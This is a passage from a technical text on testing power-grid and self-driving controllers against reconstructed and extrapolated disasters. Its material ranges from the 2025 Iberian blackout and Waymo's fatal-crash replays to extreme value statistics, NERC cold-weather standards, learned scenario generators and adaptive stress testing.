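Either controlling voltage at the renewable plants or leaving their output unchanged prevents all plant trips. In another case, tripped plants keep absorbing reactive power, which could hardly occur in practice but isolates the feedback. The first plant trips at the same time as in the main run, but far fewer plants trip afterward.

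In several other cases the area still separates, but in a different way. Without overvoltage relays, for example, it stays connected to its neighbours for more than a minute, until a slow swing between them grows too large. An evaluator who recorded only whether the area separated would miss this change and conclude that the relays made no difference.

### How well does the model match?

The sequence in the main run resembles the one in Spain, but a plant labelled Seville trips first instead of Granada, after 15 seconds rather than 57. The model then loses 2,870 megawatts within two seconds, whereas the two later bursts in Spain came to 727 and 928 megawatts. The model's links to the outside are still stronger than Iberia's.

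Measured from the first large trip, the separation in the model's main run comes far too fast. It takes 4.1 seconds, whereas the first large trip that day, near Granada, came about 24 seconds before the lines to France opened. Albustami and Taha instead compare the 4.1 seconds with the 5.1 seconds between the first Badajoz trip and the opening of those lines, which makes the match look closer than it is. One variation, with a starting margin of 3% instead of 1%, comes closer to the real timing, with the first trip at 42 seconds and separation 17 seconds later. However, its mechanism fits the event less well, because only four plants trip before the separation, which follows a growing swing.

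ENTSO-E's panel also had trouble reproducing the start of the cascade. Albustami and Taha report that the voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. Static models calculate steady states, so they leave out fast changes in the controls. Some of the missing rise could also have come from small generators that nobody was monitoring. Bialek notes that the causes of many trips are still unknown because of this lack of monitoring. The panel's account therefore explains how high voltage turned into a cascade better than why the voltage rose so quickly.

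A model that reproduces a disaster supports its causal account only to the extent that rival accounts would have failed to reproduce it. Someone who can adjust ten groups of assumptions until the grid collapses has a good chance of finding a combination that works, whether or not it is the right one. The fit becomes more convincing if the model also predicts something that played no part in the tuning. For Spain, a good test would be to run the same model on 22 and 24 April 2025, when voltages swung widely but the grid survived. (How to validate simulators in general is a later topic.)

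### Why rival investigators could each be right

The parties to the dispute over the blackout also ran counterfactuals, and each concluded that someone else was at fault. Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, blamed conventional power plants. Its operations chief said there would have been no blackout if the plants had controlled the voltage as they should have, according to Power Technology.

Luis Rouco and two colleagues at Comillas university in Madrid reached a different conclusion in a study for the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola. They calculated how much more renewable generation southern Spain could have lost at 12:30 before the voltage became uncontrollable. At a substation near Seville, the margin was 1,268 megawatts, less than the 1,635 megawatts that the government's committee counted as lost in the three main trips. If five gas-fired plants had been running in Andalusia,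 as they were two days later, the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts. Reversing Red Eléctrica's switching of lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised it to 2,964 megawatts.

All these claims can be true at once. When a disaster needs several conditions together, removing any one of them prevents it, so each investigator can find something that someone else could have done differently to prevent it. The counterfactuals identify what could have prevented the blackout, but who should have done it depends on the rules and on what each party knew.

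Albustami and Taha's results cast some doubt on Redeia's version. When they let the conventional units regulate voltage normally, the first trip came only 4.5 seconds later and the area still separated. But five of the model's 12 units were already absorbing as much reactive power as they could at the start, so the result may reflect the small number of units in the model more than how well Spain's plants could have performed.

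Rouco's second counterfactual has a different weakness. It removes the side effect of switching those lines but leaves out the swings that Red Eléctrica switched them to stop. Without the switching, those swings might have continued or grown.

Changing one condition at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the failure. Suppose a cascade will start if either of two relays has a bad setting, and both do. Correcting only one doesn't prevent the cascade, so each setting appears harmless. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and a study that tests all ten together and then removes each one in turn, leaving the other nine in place, examines only eleven.

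### A quicker check for dangerous events

A full simulation of every possible event takes too long for a control room, so Albustami and Taha also devised a shortcut. For each event $j$ and each relay $i$, it calculates

$$K_{ij} = \frac{\text{voltage rise at relay } i \text{ caused by event } j}{\text{distance of relay } i \text{ below its tripping voltage}}$$

If $K_{ij}$ reaches 1, the event uses up the relay's whole margin. The method then treats the loss of that plant as a new event and adds its effects to those of the first. Suppose that losing plant A uses 110% of plant B's margin and 70% of plant C's. B is then at risk. If losing B would use another 40% of C's margin, C's total is 110% and the cascade reaches it too. The calculation stops when no further relay's total reaches 1. For relays with a time delay, the method also checks whether the voltage stays high for long enough to trip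 them.

They compared the method with full simulations of 185 events on four standard test grids. In the simulations, 55 of these events were dangerous, meaning they tripped at least one more plant within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with five safe ones. It certified 122 events as safe, and none of them tripped another plant. Screening was 9 to 42 times as fast as simulation.

This is a good result for a shortcut, but it shows only that the quick calculation agrees with a slower simulation of the same grid models. If the models contain a wrong relay setting, both calculations will be wrong. Even if the 55 dangerous events had been a random sample, missing none of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5.3%, by the zero-failure rule.

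Applied to the 2,000-bus grid as it stood just before the fall in renewable output, the method flagged that fall as dangerous, along with 45 of the other 73 events. An operator would have learned that the grid was fragile but not which event to expect. That may be enough, because the sensible response is to restore the margin rather than guard against one particular event.

The method is difficult to use in practice because of the data it requires. It needs the voltage at each relay, and with good measurements of this it could certify 110 of the 185 test events. With measurements only from the transmission side, it had too little information about 98% of the plants and could certify none of the events. Uncertainty of one percentage point in the relays' tripping voltages also removed almost every certificate. According to ENTSO-E's panel, many Spanish plants had settings that did not meet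 the requirements, so an operator who relied on the official values could have certified plants that were about to trip.

### Was the Iberian blackout foreseeable?

Red Eléctrica reported that voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09 on the morning of 28 April. Two transformers supplying the railway near Zaragoza tripped, although the transmission voltage was within limits, and Red Eléctrica suggests that this may have been a prelude to the later trips. The company nevertheless wrote in the same report that at noon there was no sign that could even remotely have predicted what followed. Voltages had also moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April, according to Rouco. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that the number of units scheduled to control voltage on 28 April was the lowest of the year.

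Evidence of this kind invites hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once we know it happened. An investigator who knows about the blackout will look for unusual readings in the period before it and usually find some. The swings of 22 and 24 April now look like warnings, but neither day ended in a blackout. Rouco also devised a measure of how fast the voltage changes, which clearly separates the troubled April days from 5 May, but he chose both the measure and the days after the event. To learn whether the measure would have helped, someone would have to apply it to every day of the year and count the false alarms. Better still, analysts could review the morning's data from many days, without knowing which day ended in a blackout, and say which days they would have acted on.

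The opposite error is to make the disaster look like an extraordinary coincidence. Red Eléctrica counted the failures that day as separate contingencies, reaching "N-12". If 12 independent failures each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 12 would be one in $10^{24}$. But many of the listed failures were plants tripping because earlier trips had raised the voltage, so once the cascade began, the probability of the next trip was closer to 100% than to 1%.

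According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants as a shortfall before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. Engineers knew about the weakness, though they may not have known how little margin remained. Albustami and Taha similarly think the minute-by-minute course of the blackout would have been hard to predict, but that the mechanism behind it was visible in advance. An evaluator should expect a safety claim to account for mechanisms like this one. An evaluator can find out that many plants have small margins, and that losing one plant will shrink the others', without predicting the date of a disaster.

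Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well.

### Missing settings in South Australia and a mode change in Curaçao

A reconstruction can be most informative when it fails to reproduce the disaster. On 28 September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Many of the state's wind turbines could ride through a single dip, but a protection setting limited the number of dips they could ride through in quick succession. Nine wind farms cut their output by a combined 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The main link to the neighbouring state of Victoria overloaded and disconnected, and the whole state of South Australia lost power. The market operator, AEMO, found in its investigation that it had not known about the setting because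 the models the wind farms had supplied did not include it.

A simulation of the storm using those models would have shown the wind farms still running. A test with a single dip would not have exposed the error either, because the turbines did ride through single dips. The mismatch between the model and the recordings was the clue that a condition was missing. Spain's plants had a similar problem because their behaviour depended on relay settings that the grid operators did not fully know.

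The control settings of one generating unit contributed to Curaçao's blackout on 27 August 2025. A large change in wind generation disturbed the island's frequency, and the units at the Dokweg power station raised their output in response. One unit reached its temperature limit and automatically cut back five times in a row. The operator then switched it from "droop" mode, in which a unit adjusts its output as the frequency changes, to constant active power. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao’s August 2025 Blackout*, the consultancy Laborelec considered that decision understandable. But the switch also put the unit into constant power factor, so it stopped supporting the voltage. Its reactive setting was wrong for the situation, and the island lost power.

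The operator meant to change one condition but changed two. The switch would have appeared harmless in a model that represented it only as a change in active power, so the evaluator has to reproduce the control logic. Laborelec also concluded that the island's new battery system would "very likely" have prevented the blackout if it had been fully in service. The hedge is appropriate because the battery would have had to respond correctly to a disturbance it had never handled. The power company has since changed the switching logic and the procedure for using it, which addresses the cause more directly than the battery would.

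### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Reconstructed car crashes allow a cleaner experiment, because the evaluator can replace one driver and leave the road and the other vehicle unchanged. Waymo's engineers did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), using 72 fatal crashes from a ten-year period in and around Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its robotaxis. In many of the crashes, Waymo's controller could replace either driver, so they ran 91 simulations. The controller replaced the driver who started the conflict in 52 simulations and the driver who had to respond in the other 39.

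In the initiator's role, the controller avoided all 52 crashes. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes* attributes this to competent driving and following the rules of the road. The result is real, but the test was not very demanding. For example, if a person caused a crash by running a red light, a controller would avoid it just by stopping at the light.

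The other 39 simulations were harder because somebody else created the danger. The controller avoided 32 of these crashes (82%) and made another 4 (10%) less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck the car from behind and the controller made no difference.

A sober and attentive person might also have avoided many of these crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the controller with a model of an unimpaired human who never looks away from the danger. They left out the cars struck from behind and studied 16 cases in which a conflict still arose. The controller removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the human model 84%, so any driver paying full attention could have achieved most of the benefit. Even so, the controller left less than half as much risk as the human model (7% compared with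 16%).

The human model takes over only once the conflict has begun, and until then the car follows the controller's own driving. This isolates the quality of the emergency response but hides any difference in how the car got into the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) gives an example. One software release began to slow down where the previous one had passed, and the number of simulated collisions rose. The change also altered when the human model began evasive action, so the benchmark changed along with the controller. The release still met Waymo's acceptance criteria, and Waymo made no further changes.

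A more serious limit is that every crash in the Chandler study is one that a human driver had. Let $H$ stand for the situations in which a human would crash and $M$ for a crash by the machine. Then

$$P(M) = P(M \mid H)\,P(H) + P(M \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)$$

The Chandler simulations provide evidence about $P(M \mid H)$ but not about $P(M \mid \text{not } H)$, which covers failures peculiar to machines, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle or waiting in a junction for remote help. Since almost all driving is in the second category, even a tiny failure rate there can dominate the total. Suppose that humans have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and that the controller would prevent 90% of them, leaving 0.1. If the controller also has a failure mode of its own that causes two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the total is 2.1, more than double the human rate, but the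 Chandler results would be the same.

An evaluator can look for such failures by starting from the machine's own driving. During testing, the person at the wheel sometimes takes over, and the recording alone doesn't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo worked this out. Engineers gave the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, then simulated what it would have done. They then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.

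Cars that overlap in a simulation would not always have crashed in reality. If the simulated car brakes where the test driver had kept going, the recording of the car behind will run through it, although a real driver would probably have braked too. Engineers therefore simulated the other driver's reaction where necessary, and the result then depended on how well they had modelled that driver. Waymo also used the collisions from such simulations to check that its set of more than 13,000 test scenarios covered the difficulties its cars had met. The check can't cover difficulties that no car has yet met, or that the person at the wheel did not recognise in time to take over.

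## Building scenarios more extreme than the record

A test set built from past disasters contains no scenario worse than the worst of them. To test more severe scenarios, evaluators extrapolate from the extremes they have measured, work through combinations of outages, simulate weather that disables many components at once, or train a generative model to produce new scenes. Each method relies on assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed.

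### Extrapolating from the largest values on record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. The evaluator chooses a high threshold $u$ and keeps only the measurements above it. If they are independent and the underlying distribution doesn't change, then for most common distributions they approximately follow the generalized Pareto formula:

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

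The scale $\sigma$ sets the size of a typical excess over the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger values become rare. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have a maximum. If it is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if it is positive, the tail falls much more slowly, as a power of $x$.

If measurements pass the threshold $m$ times a year on average, the level they exceed once in $T$ years, called the return level, is

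$$x_T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(mT)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

or $u + \sigma \ln(mT)$ when $\xi$ is zero. Suppose that gusts at a power line exceed 25 metres per second twice a year and that $\sigma$ is 3. The table gives the return levels in metres per second for three shapes.

| Return period | $\xi = -0.2$ | $\xi = 0$ | $\xi = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 31.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| 100 years | 34.8 | 40.9 | 53.3 |
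| 1,000 years | 36.7 | 47.8 | 78.6 |

Ten years of measurements would include about 20 such gusts. The standard error of $\xi$ is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ exceedances, or about 0.22 here, which is too large to distinguish reliably between the three columns. Forty years of measurements would only halve it. The columns give fairly similar speeds for the 10-year gust. But wind force rises with the square of the speed, so the 100-year gust in the right-hand column would push on the line 2.3 times as hard as the one in the left-hand column.

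### From near misses to crashes

Traffic researchers use the same formula to estimate crash rates from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first concrete model of this kind. The researcher reverses the sign of the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero. For near misses under 1.5 seconds, $u$ is $-1.5$, and the probability that such a near miss ends in a crash is

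$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\xi = -0.1$, $R$ is about one in 1,000, so a junction with 2,000 such near misses a year would have about two crashes a year on average. With $\xi = 0$, $R$ is about one in 150. With $\xi = -0.2$, the tail ends exactly at zero, so under the model a near miss never becomes a crash.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each junction five times with each of two models, a standard rule-based one and one trained on recordings of real traffic. Extrapolating from the trained model's near misses gave crash frequencies in line with police records for 2021 to 2023. The rule-based model gave no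 meaningful prediction, presumably because nobody had calibrated it to those junctions. The method evidently needs realistic near misses. But the test was lenient, because three years of records give only a very rough estimate of a junction's crash rate. A junction with three crashes in that time has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes per year.

Self-driving cars can also record near misses. Anis and colleagues used near misses in the cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).

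### How heavy is the tail of blackout sizes?

Blackout sizes seem to follow a power law above some size $s_0$. A blackout larger than $s_0$ then has probability $(s_0/s)^\alpha$ of exceeding $s$, which corresponds to a shape parameter of $\xi = 1/\alpha$. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found $\alpha$ close to 1 in North American data. At $\alpha = 1$, blackouts larger than $10 s_0$ are only ten times as rare as those larger than $s_0$. If the tail were exponential, with blackouts above $s_0$ exceeding it by $s_0$ on average, they would be about 8,000 times as rare.

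*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects estimates from other countries. These are exponents of the probability density, so subtracting 1 from each gives $\alpha$, which is 0.6 for New Zealand, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China.

When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never converges. Occasionally a new blackout causes a larger loss than all the previous ones combined. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) found this problem in the costs of outages on local networks. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), which uses data from five American utilities, avoids it by averaging the logarithm of the cost.

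No real blackout can be infinitely large, because a grid has a finite number of customers. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) therefore ends the tail at the largest possible blackout, and states that the data are unlikely to contain that blackout already. The average blackout size depends heavily on this endpoint. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the largest possible blackout is $M$ times $s_0$, the average is $\sqrt{M}\,s_0$. Raising $M$ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the average by ten, although the recorded blackouts may fit both values equally well.

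Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail. Under one theory, self-organized criticality, grids drift towards a state in which a disturbance can spread to any size. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the tail to city sizes, because a few cities are enormous and a blackout that reaches one cuts off millions of people. The paper reports similar values of $\alpha$ for American cities and blackouts, with a finite mean for both. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), however, concluded that a power law could not describe all of its data.

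*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) acknowledges that extrapolating past the largest observed blackout is very uncertain, but argues that doing so is better than ignoring the risk. That argument seems right for a utility deciding how much to spend on resilience. Extrapolation helps less with evaluating one controller, because the curve combines blackouts with many causes and the controller may affect only a few of them.

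### When the disaster has a new mechanism

Extrapolation assumes that the same process produces both the moderate extremes and the worst ones. Suppose that one exceedance in 1,000 comes from a separate mechanism with far larger consequences. A record of 80 exceedances has a 92% chance of containing none of these. A curve fitted to that record may then match all 80 points closely and still be badly wrong about the worst cases.

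Before the Iberian blackout, voltage measurements could have helped an engineer estimate how often the voltage would reach the plants' tripping points, but not predict that each trip would raise the voltage at other plants, because that feedback began only after the first plants tripped. Near misses between human drivers are similarly uninformative about robotaxis that block a junction while waiting for remote help.

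### Trying every pair of outages

Enumeration requires no curve. The evaluator lists the components, removes them in every combination of a given size and simulates each result. A grid with $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples, so a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one second per simulation, the pairs take about six days, the triples more than five years and combinations of four about 1,300 years. These times cover only a single state of the grid. Yang, Imberg and Flannagan (2026) note in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* that crash scenarios are also too numerous to enumerate.

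Simulating pairs of failures is still manageable if the simulation is simple enough. In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated almost every possible double line failure on a simplified European grid with 600 nodes and 1,042 connections. They covered a full year in three-hour steps at several levels of carbon emissions, with about 1.1 billion double failures at each level. The reference case, at 58% of 1990 emissions, resembles the present system.

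In every case the grid started out N-1 secure. The simulation removed two lines, recalculated the power flows and removed any line that was now overloaded. It repeated these steps until nothing was overloaded or the grid had split into separate areas. An area with too much or too little generation then changes frequency at a rate of

$$\text{RoCoF} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal 50 hertz, $\Delta P$ is the power imbalance and $E$ is the energy stored in spinning machines. Titz and colleagues counted an area as blacked out if the rate was above 1 hertz per second in either direction. Take an imbalance of 10 gigawatts. With 367 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the lowest value for the whole grid in the reference case, the rate is 0.68 and the area survives. With 180, the lowest value in the zero-emission case, it is 1.39 and the area goes dark.

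As emissions approached zero, the number of blackouts rose roughly tenfold. Blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand became about a hundred times as frequent but remained rare. Many grid splits occurred in familiar places, such as Italy's Alpine border, where the 2003 blackout began, and the border between Spain and France. Others were new, including the separation of areas around the North Sea when wind output was high. At 20% of 1990 emissions, reinforcing twelve lines brought the risk of the most severe blackouts back to the reference level, at a cost of about €140 million a year. This works only if operators keep the added capacity in reserve rather than using it for trade.

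The model's simplifications bias its results in different directions. It keeps transmission capacity fixed while the power stations change, which probably exaggerates the growth in risk. It tracks only active power, so it can't produce a voltage cascade like the one in Spain in 2025. It also uses the weather of a single year, 2013, which Titz and colleagues chose because it was representative. Although the enumeration covers nearly every pair of lines, it therefore includes hardly any extreme weather.

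The results are also conditional on two lines failing, and every pair counts equally, even though two circuits on the same towers are much more likely to fail together than two lines a thousand kilometres apart. To get an actual blackout rate, an evaluator would have to know how likely each pair is to fail together, which depends largely on what the lines have in common.

### How cold, heat and storms defeat independence

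Suppose a grid has 20 power plants, each out of service 5% of the time, and runs short of power when eight or more are out. If outages are independent, a shortage happens on about one day in 350,000, or roughly once every 960 years.

Now suppose that one day in 1,000 is extremely cold and that each plant has a 40% chance of failing on such a day. On all other days the chance is 4.965%, which keeps each plant's average at 5%. On an extremely cold day, the chance of losing eight or more plants is 58%. The grid now runs short about once every 4.7 years, roughly 200 times as often as in the first case, but a table of individual plants' average outage rates would be the same in both cases.

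Real storms are much more like the second case. WFAE (2023) reports that Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 took out 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity across the eastern United States. In a fleet of 1,000 plants of 500 megawatts each, with independent 5% outage rates, a loss that large would be 19 standard deviations above the average. The cold had frozen plant equipment and pipelines and slowed gas production, so a fuel shortage could stop even plants still in working order.

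Evaluators can usefully run old weather through a model of the present grid, since weather records go back much further than the operating record of any recent mix of plants. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) did this for Texas after the disastrous storm of February 2021. It found nine severe shortages in the simulated years and concluded that such events were to be expected even before the storm. The size of the shortages depended mainly on the assumed temperature at which gas plants fail, and the available outage data were too poor to establish that temperature for each plant. This remains a weak point, and *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) notes that researchers have studied generator failure in prolonged cold far less than heatwaves and wind damage.

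### What the US standard requires

American planners now have to test their grids against extreme temperatures. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory grid standards, submitted the rule, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, in December 2024. FERC (2025) approved it the following February, with a phase-in over five years.

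At least once every five years, planners must study one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event for their zone. They must choose each event from the 20 most extreme in at least 40 years of temperature data, ranked by three-day average. They then adjust demand, generation and transmission for the temperature and simulate the loss of further equipment, such as a single generator or two circuits on the same towers. They must also run a variation with different generation, demand or power transfers.

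The minimum is not very severe. If the 20 events in a 40-year record came from 20 separate cold spells, the mildest would recur about every two years. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) recommends harsher events, such as the cold of December 1989 for Texas and the Southeast. But it identifies December 1983 as the most extreme cold event in its 43-year record and recommends events from 1989, 1990 and 1994. The selection uses only temperature and leaves out hurricanes, wildfires and long periods without wind or sun. It also doesn't use climate projections, although the main dataset has them up to 2099. FERC expects NERC to add these later.

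A more important weakness is that planners themselves estimate the effect of the common cause. If they assume that the cold disables 10% of gas plants when it would really disable 30%, the simulation starts with far too many plants running, and removing one more generator hardly corrects this. The requirement to act is also limited. Planners must write a corrective plan if the main study shows that the grid can't run normally or can't withstand a single loss. But if losing two circuits on the same towers could start a cascade, they only have to evaluate and document possible remedies.

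Planners can work from a near miss in the winter of 2026. FERC and NERC reported in September that generator outages during storms Fern and Gianna were comparable to those of January 2025. NERC had put the January 2025 peak at 71,022 megawatts, about a fifth below the peak during Winter Storm Elliott. The main grid had no significant disruptions in 2026, which the two bodies credited to better preparation, new cold-weather standards and emergency government orders. They also reported that the system had been stretched over several days.

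Some of the good outcome was luck. *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), by NERC's chief executive, notes that Fern was less cold than forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. Operators still declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. An evaluator could build a scenario that keeps Fern's path but uses the colder forecast temperatures, lasts two days longer and leaves the schools open. Each change is plausible, and together they would test the grid well beyond what it went through.

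### Learned traffic models and world models

A learned generator is a neural network trained on recorded scenarios to generate new ones. Such a traffic model takes a map and the recent positions of all road users and gives a probability distribution for each one's next move. It samples a move from each distribution, updates the positions and repeats. Small differences accumulate, so the same starting point can lead to many outcomes, including some that no recording contains.

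A world model for driving extends this to sensor data. It predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and from the car's own steering and braking, so the scene responds to the driving system's actions. Many of these models also accept instructions about the weather, the road layout or other vehicles, so an evaluator can combine things that never occurred together in the training data, such as snow on a road in a city where it doesn't snow.

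Developers have become ambitious about such scenes. Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced GAIA-2 in March 2025, a world model that produces matching video from several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the time of day and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Waymo argues that Genie 3 learned about such things from its broad training on video, so the generator isn't limited to what the company's own cars have seen. (Later sections cover diffusion models trained to find failures and driving models used for reweighted estimates.)

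These examples show that a generator can produce a tornado, but not whether the generated wind moves debris correctly or how often a robotaxi will encounter a tornado.

### Can a generator know the probability of something it has never seen?

A generator learns its probabilities from the record, which contains very little information about the tail. Suppose that none of 100,000 training scenes contains a certain kind of crash. One generator gives the crash a probability of one in a million per scene, and another gives it one in ten million. The chance of finding no such crash in the training data is about 90% if the first estimate is right and 99% if the second is. The data therefore barely help to choose between the estimates, although they differ by a factor of ten. Which estimate a generator produces depends instead on its network design and training details, which nobody chose for their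 accuracy about rare crashes.

The Leeds experiment supports this objection. The learned model sometimes produced crashes, and Liu and colleagues also tried counting them directly, but the counts predicted real crash frequencies poorly, even though extrapolating from the same model's near misses had worked. The model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries, enough to include many near misses but very few crashes. It was also slow, taking about ten hours to simulate one hour at a junction. At that speed, simulating a year of traffic at a junction that has one crash a year would take about ten years.

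In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet, a weather forecasting model, on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It remained about as accurate for global weather overall, but it could not use what it had learned from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

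Defenders of learned generators can reply that engineers can draw on more than the recordings. They can require generated cars to obey the laws of motion and generate weather with a simulator that solves the equations of the atmosphere. They can also add traffic rules, ask experienced operators what worries them, and build those hazards in by hand. An engineer who had thought about power cuts could have specified a city full of dark traffic lights before one occurred.

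Physics and expert judgement can provide convincing evidence that a scenario more extreme than the record could happen, but much weaker evidence of how often. For example, evaluators can use physics to calculate how quickly a lorry can stop, but not how often its driver will be asleep. An expert may correctly identify a hazard but misjudge its frequency by a factor of 100. Evaluators can reasonably use such a scenario to test whether a controller copes. To estimate a failure rate as well, they need separate evidence of the scenario's probability, and should show how much the estimate changes when that probability changes.

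### Testing the scenarios themselves

Some plausibility checks are mechanical. A generated car should not pass through another or brake harder than its tyres allow, and a simulated grid has to conserve energy. The evaluator should also compare the generator's output with real data as close to the tail as the data permit. Both traffic models in Leeds could reproduce the volume of traffic, but only one produced useful near misses, so checking only ordinary traffic would have been misleading. Experts can help spot implausible scenarios, but they should be able to name the law or rule that a scenario breaks. Before April 2025, many engineers might have dismissed a cascade of plants tripping on high voltage simply because they had never seen one in Europe.

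To test how well a set of scenarios covers possible disasters, an evaluator can hide a known disaster from the people building the scenarios and see whether they produce anything like it. Counting scenarios doesn't measure coverage. Titz and colleagues simulated a billion double failures without a voltage collapse, and another billion from the same model would contain none either. It is more useful to list the known failure modes and check that each has some scenarios that could trigger it, though this can't reveal a mode that is missing from the list.

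Weather alone can be a poor guide to how severe a scenario's consequences will be. The coldest day on record may be easy for a grid if it falls on a holiday, while a milder week can exhaust the gas supply. One practical test is to start from a real event such as Fern, make it colder or longer in small steps, and record when the controller fails. The evaluator should run a simple alternative controller through the same steps, because a storm that no controller could survive can't be used to judge this one. The result is a margin in degrees or days rather than a probability. If the grid fails when Fern is two degrees colder, its operators have good reason to act, even if nobody knows how often such a storm will come.

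## Searching for scenarios in which the controller fails

Changing a scenario in small steps, such as making a storm colder, works when only a few conditions vary. Half a minute of traffic has hundreds, because every other driver can brake or swerve at any moment and every sensor reading can be slightly wrong. Adversarial search uses an algorithm to look for combinations of conditions that make the controller fail, but it doesn't necessarily estimate how often those combinations occur.

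### Likely failures and absurd ones

The evaluator first decides which disturbances the search algorithm may introduce, such as a gust of wind, an error in a measured position or a swerve by another driver. A simulator runs the controller with a sequence of these disturbances and calculates a robustness score, which measures how far the run stayed from failure. In driving tests, the score is often the smallest distance between the controller's car and any other. The score lets the algorithm learn from safe runs, since a miss by half a metre is a better starting point for further search than a miss by 20 metres.

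An algorithm that only minimises this score tends to produce absurd scenarios. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment. Song and colleagues heard a similar concern from practitioners about methods that reward only breaking traffic rules.

Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure:

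$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at that moment, and $p$ is the probability density of the disturbance under the base distribution. (Grid researchers call a failure of this kind an instanton, which a later section covers.)

Suppose that a sensor's position errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that a car crashes if ten errors in a row add up to 10 metres. Ten errors of 1 metre would cause a crash, and so would one error of 10 metres followed by nine perfect readings. Compared with ten perfect readings, the logarithm of the probability density is lower by half the sum of the squared errors, which is 5 for the ten small errors and 50 for the single large one.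 The ten small errors are therefore about $e^{45}$, or $3 \times 10^{19}$, times as likely. A search that rewarded only crashes could return either sequence.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed their method while helping to validate ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the agent's actions are the disturbances.

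At each step the agent picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the agent receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so a higher total means a more likely run. If the run ends in failure, the agent also receives a fixed bonus. If it ends safely, the agent receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft. The gap between bonus and penalty must be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than an ordinary safe flight. Once the agent has found a failure, it can improve its total only by finding a more likely one.

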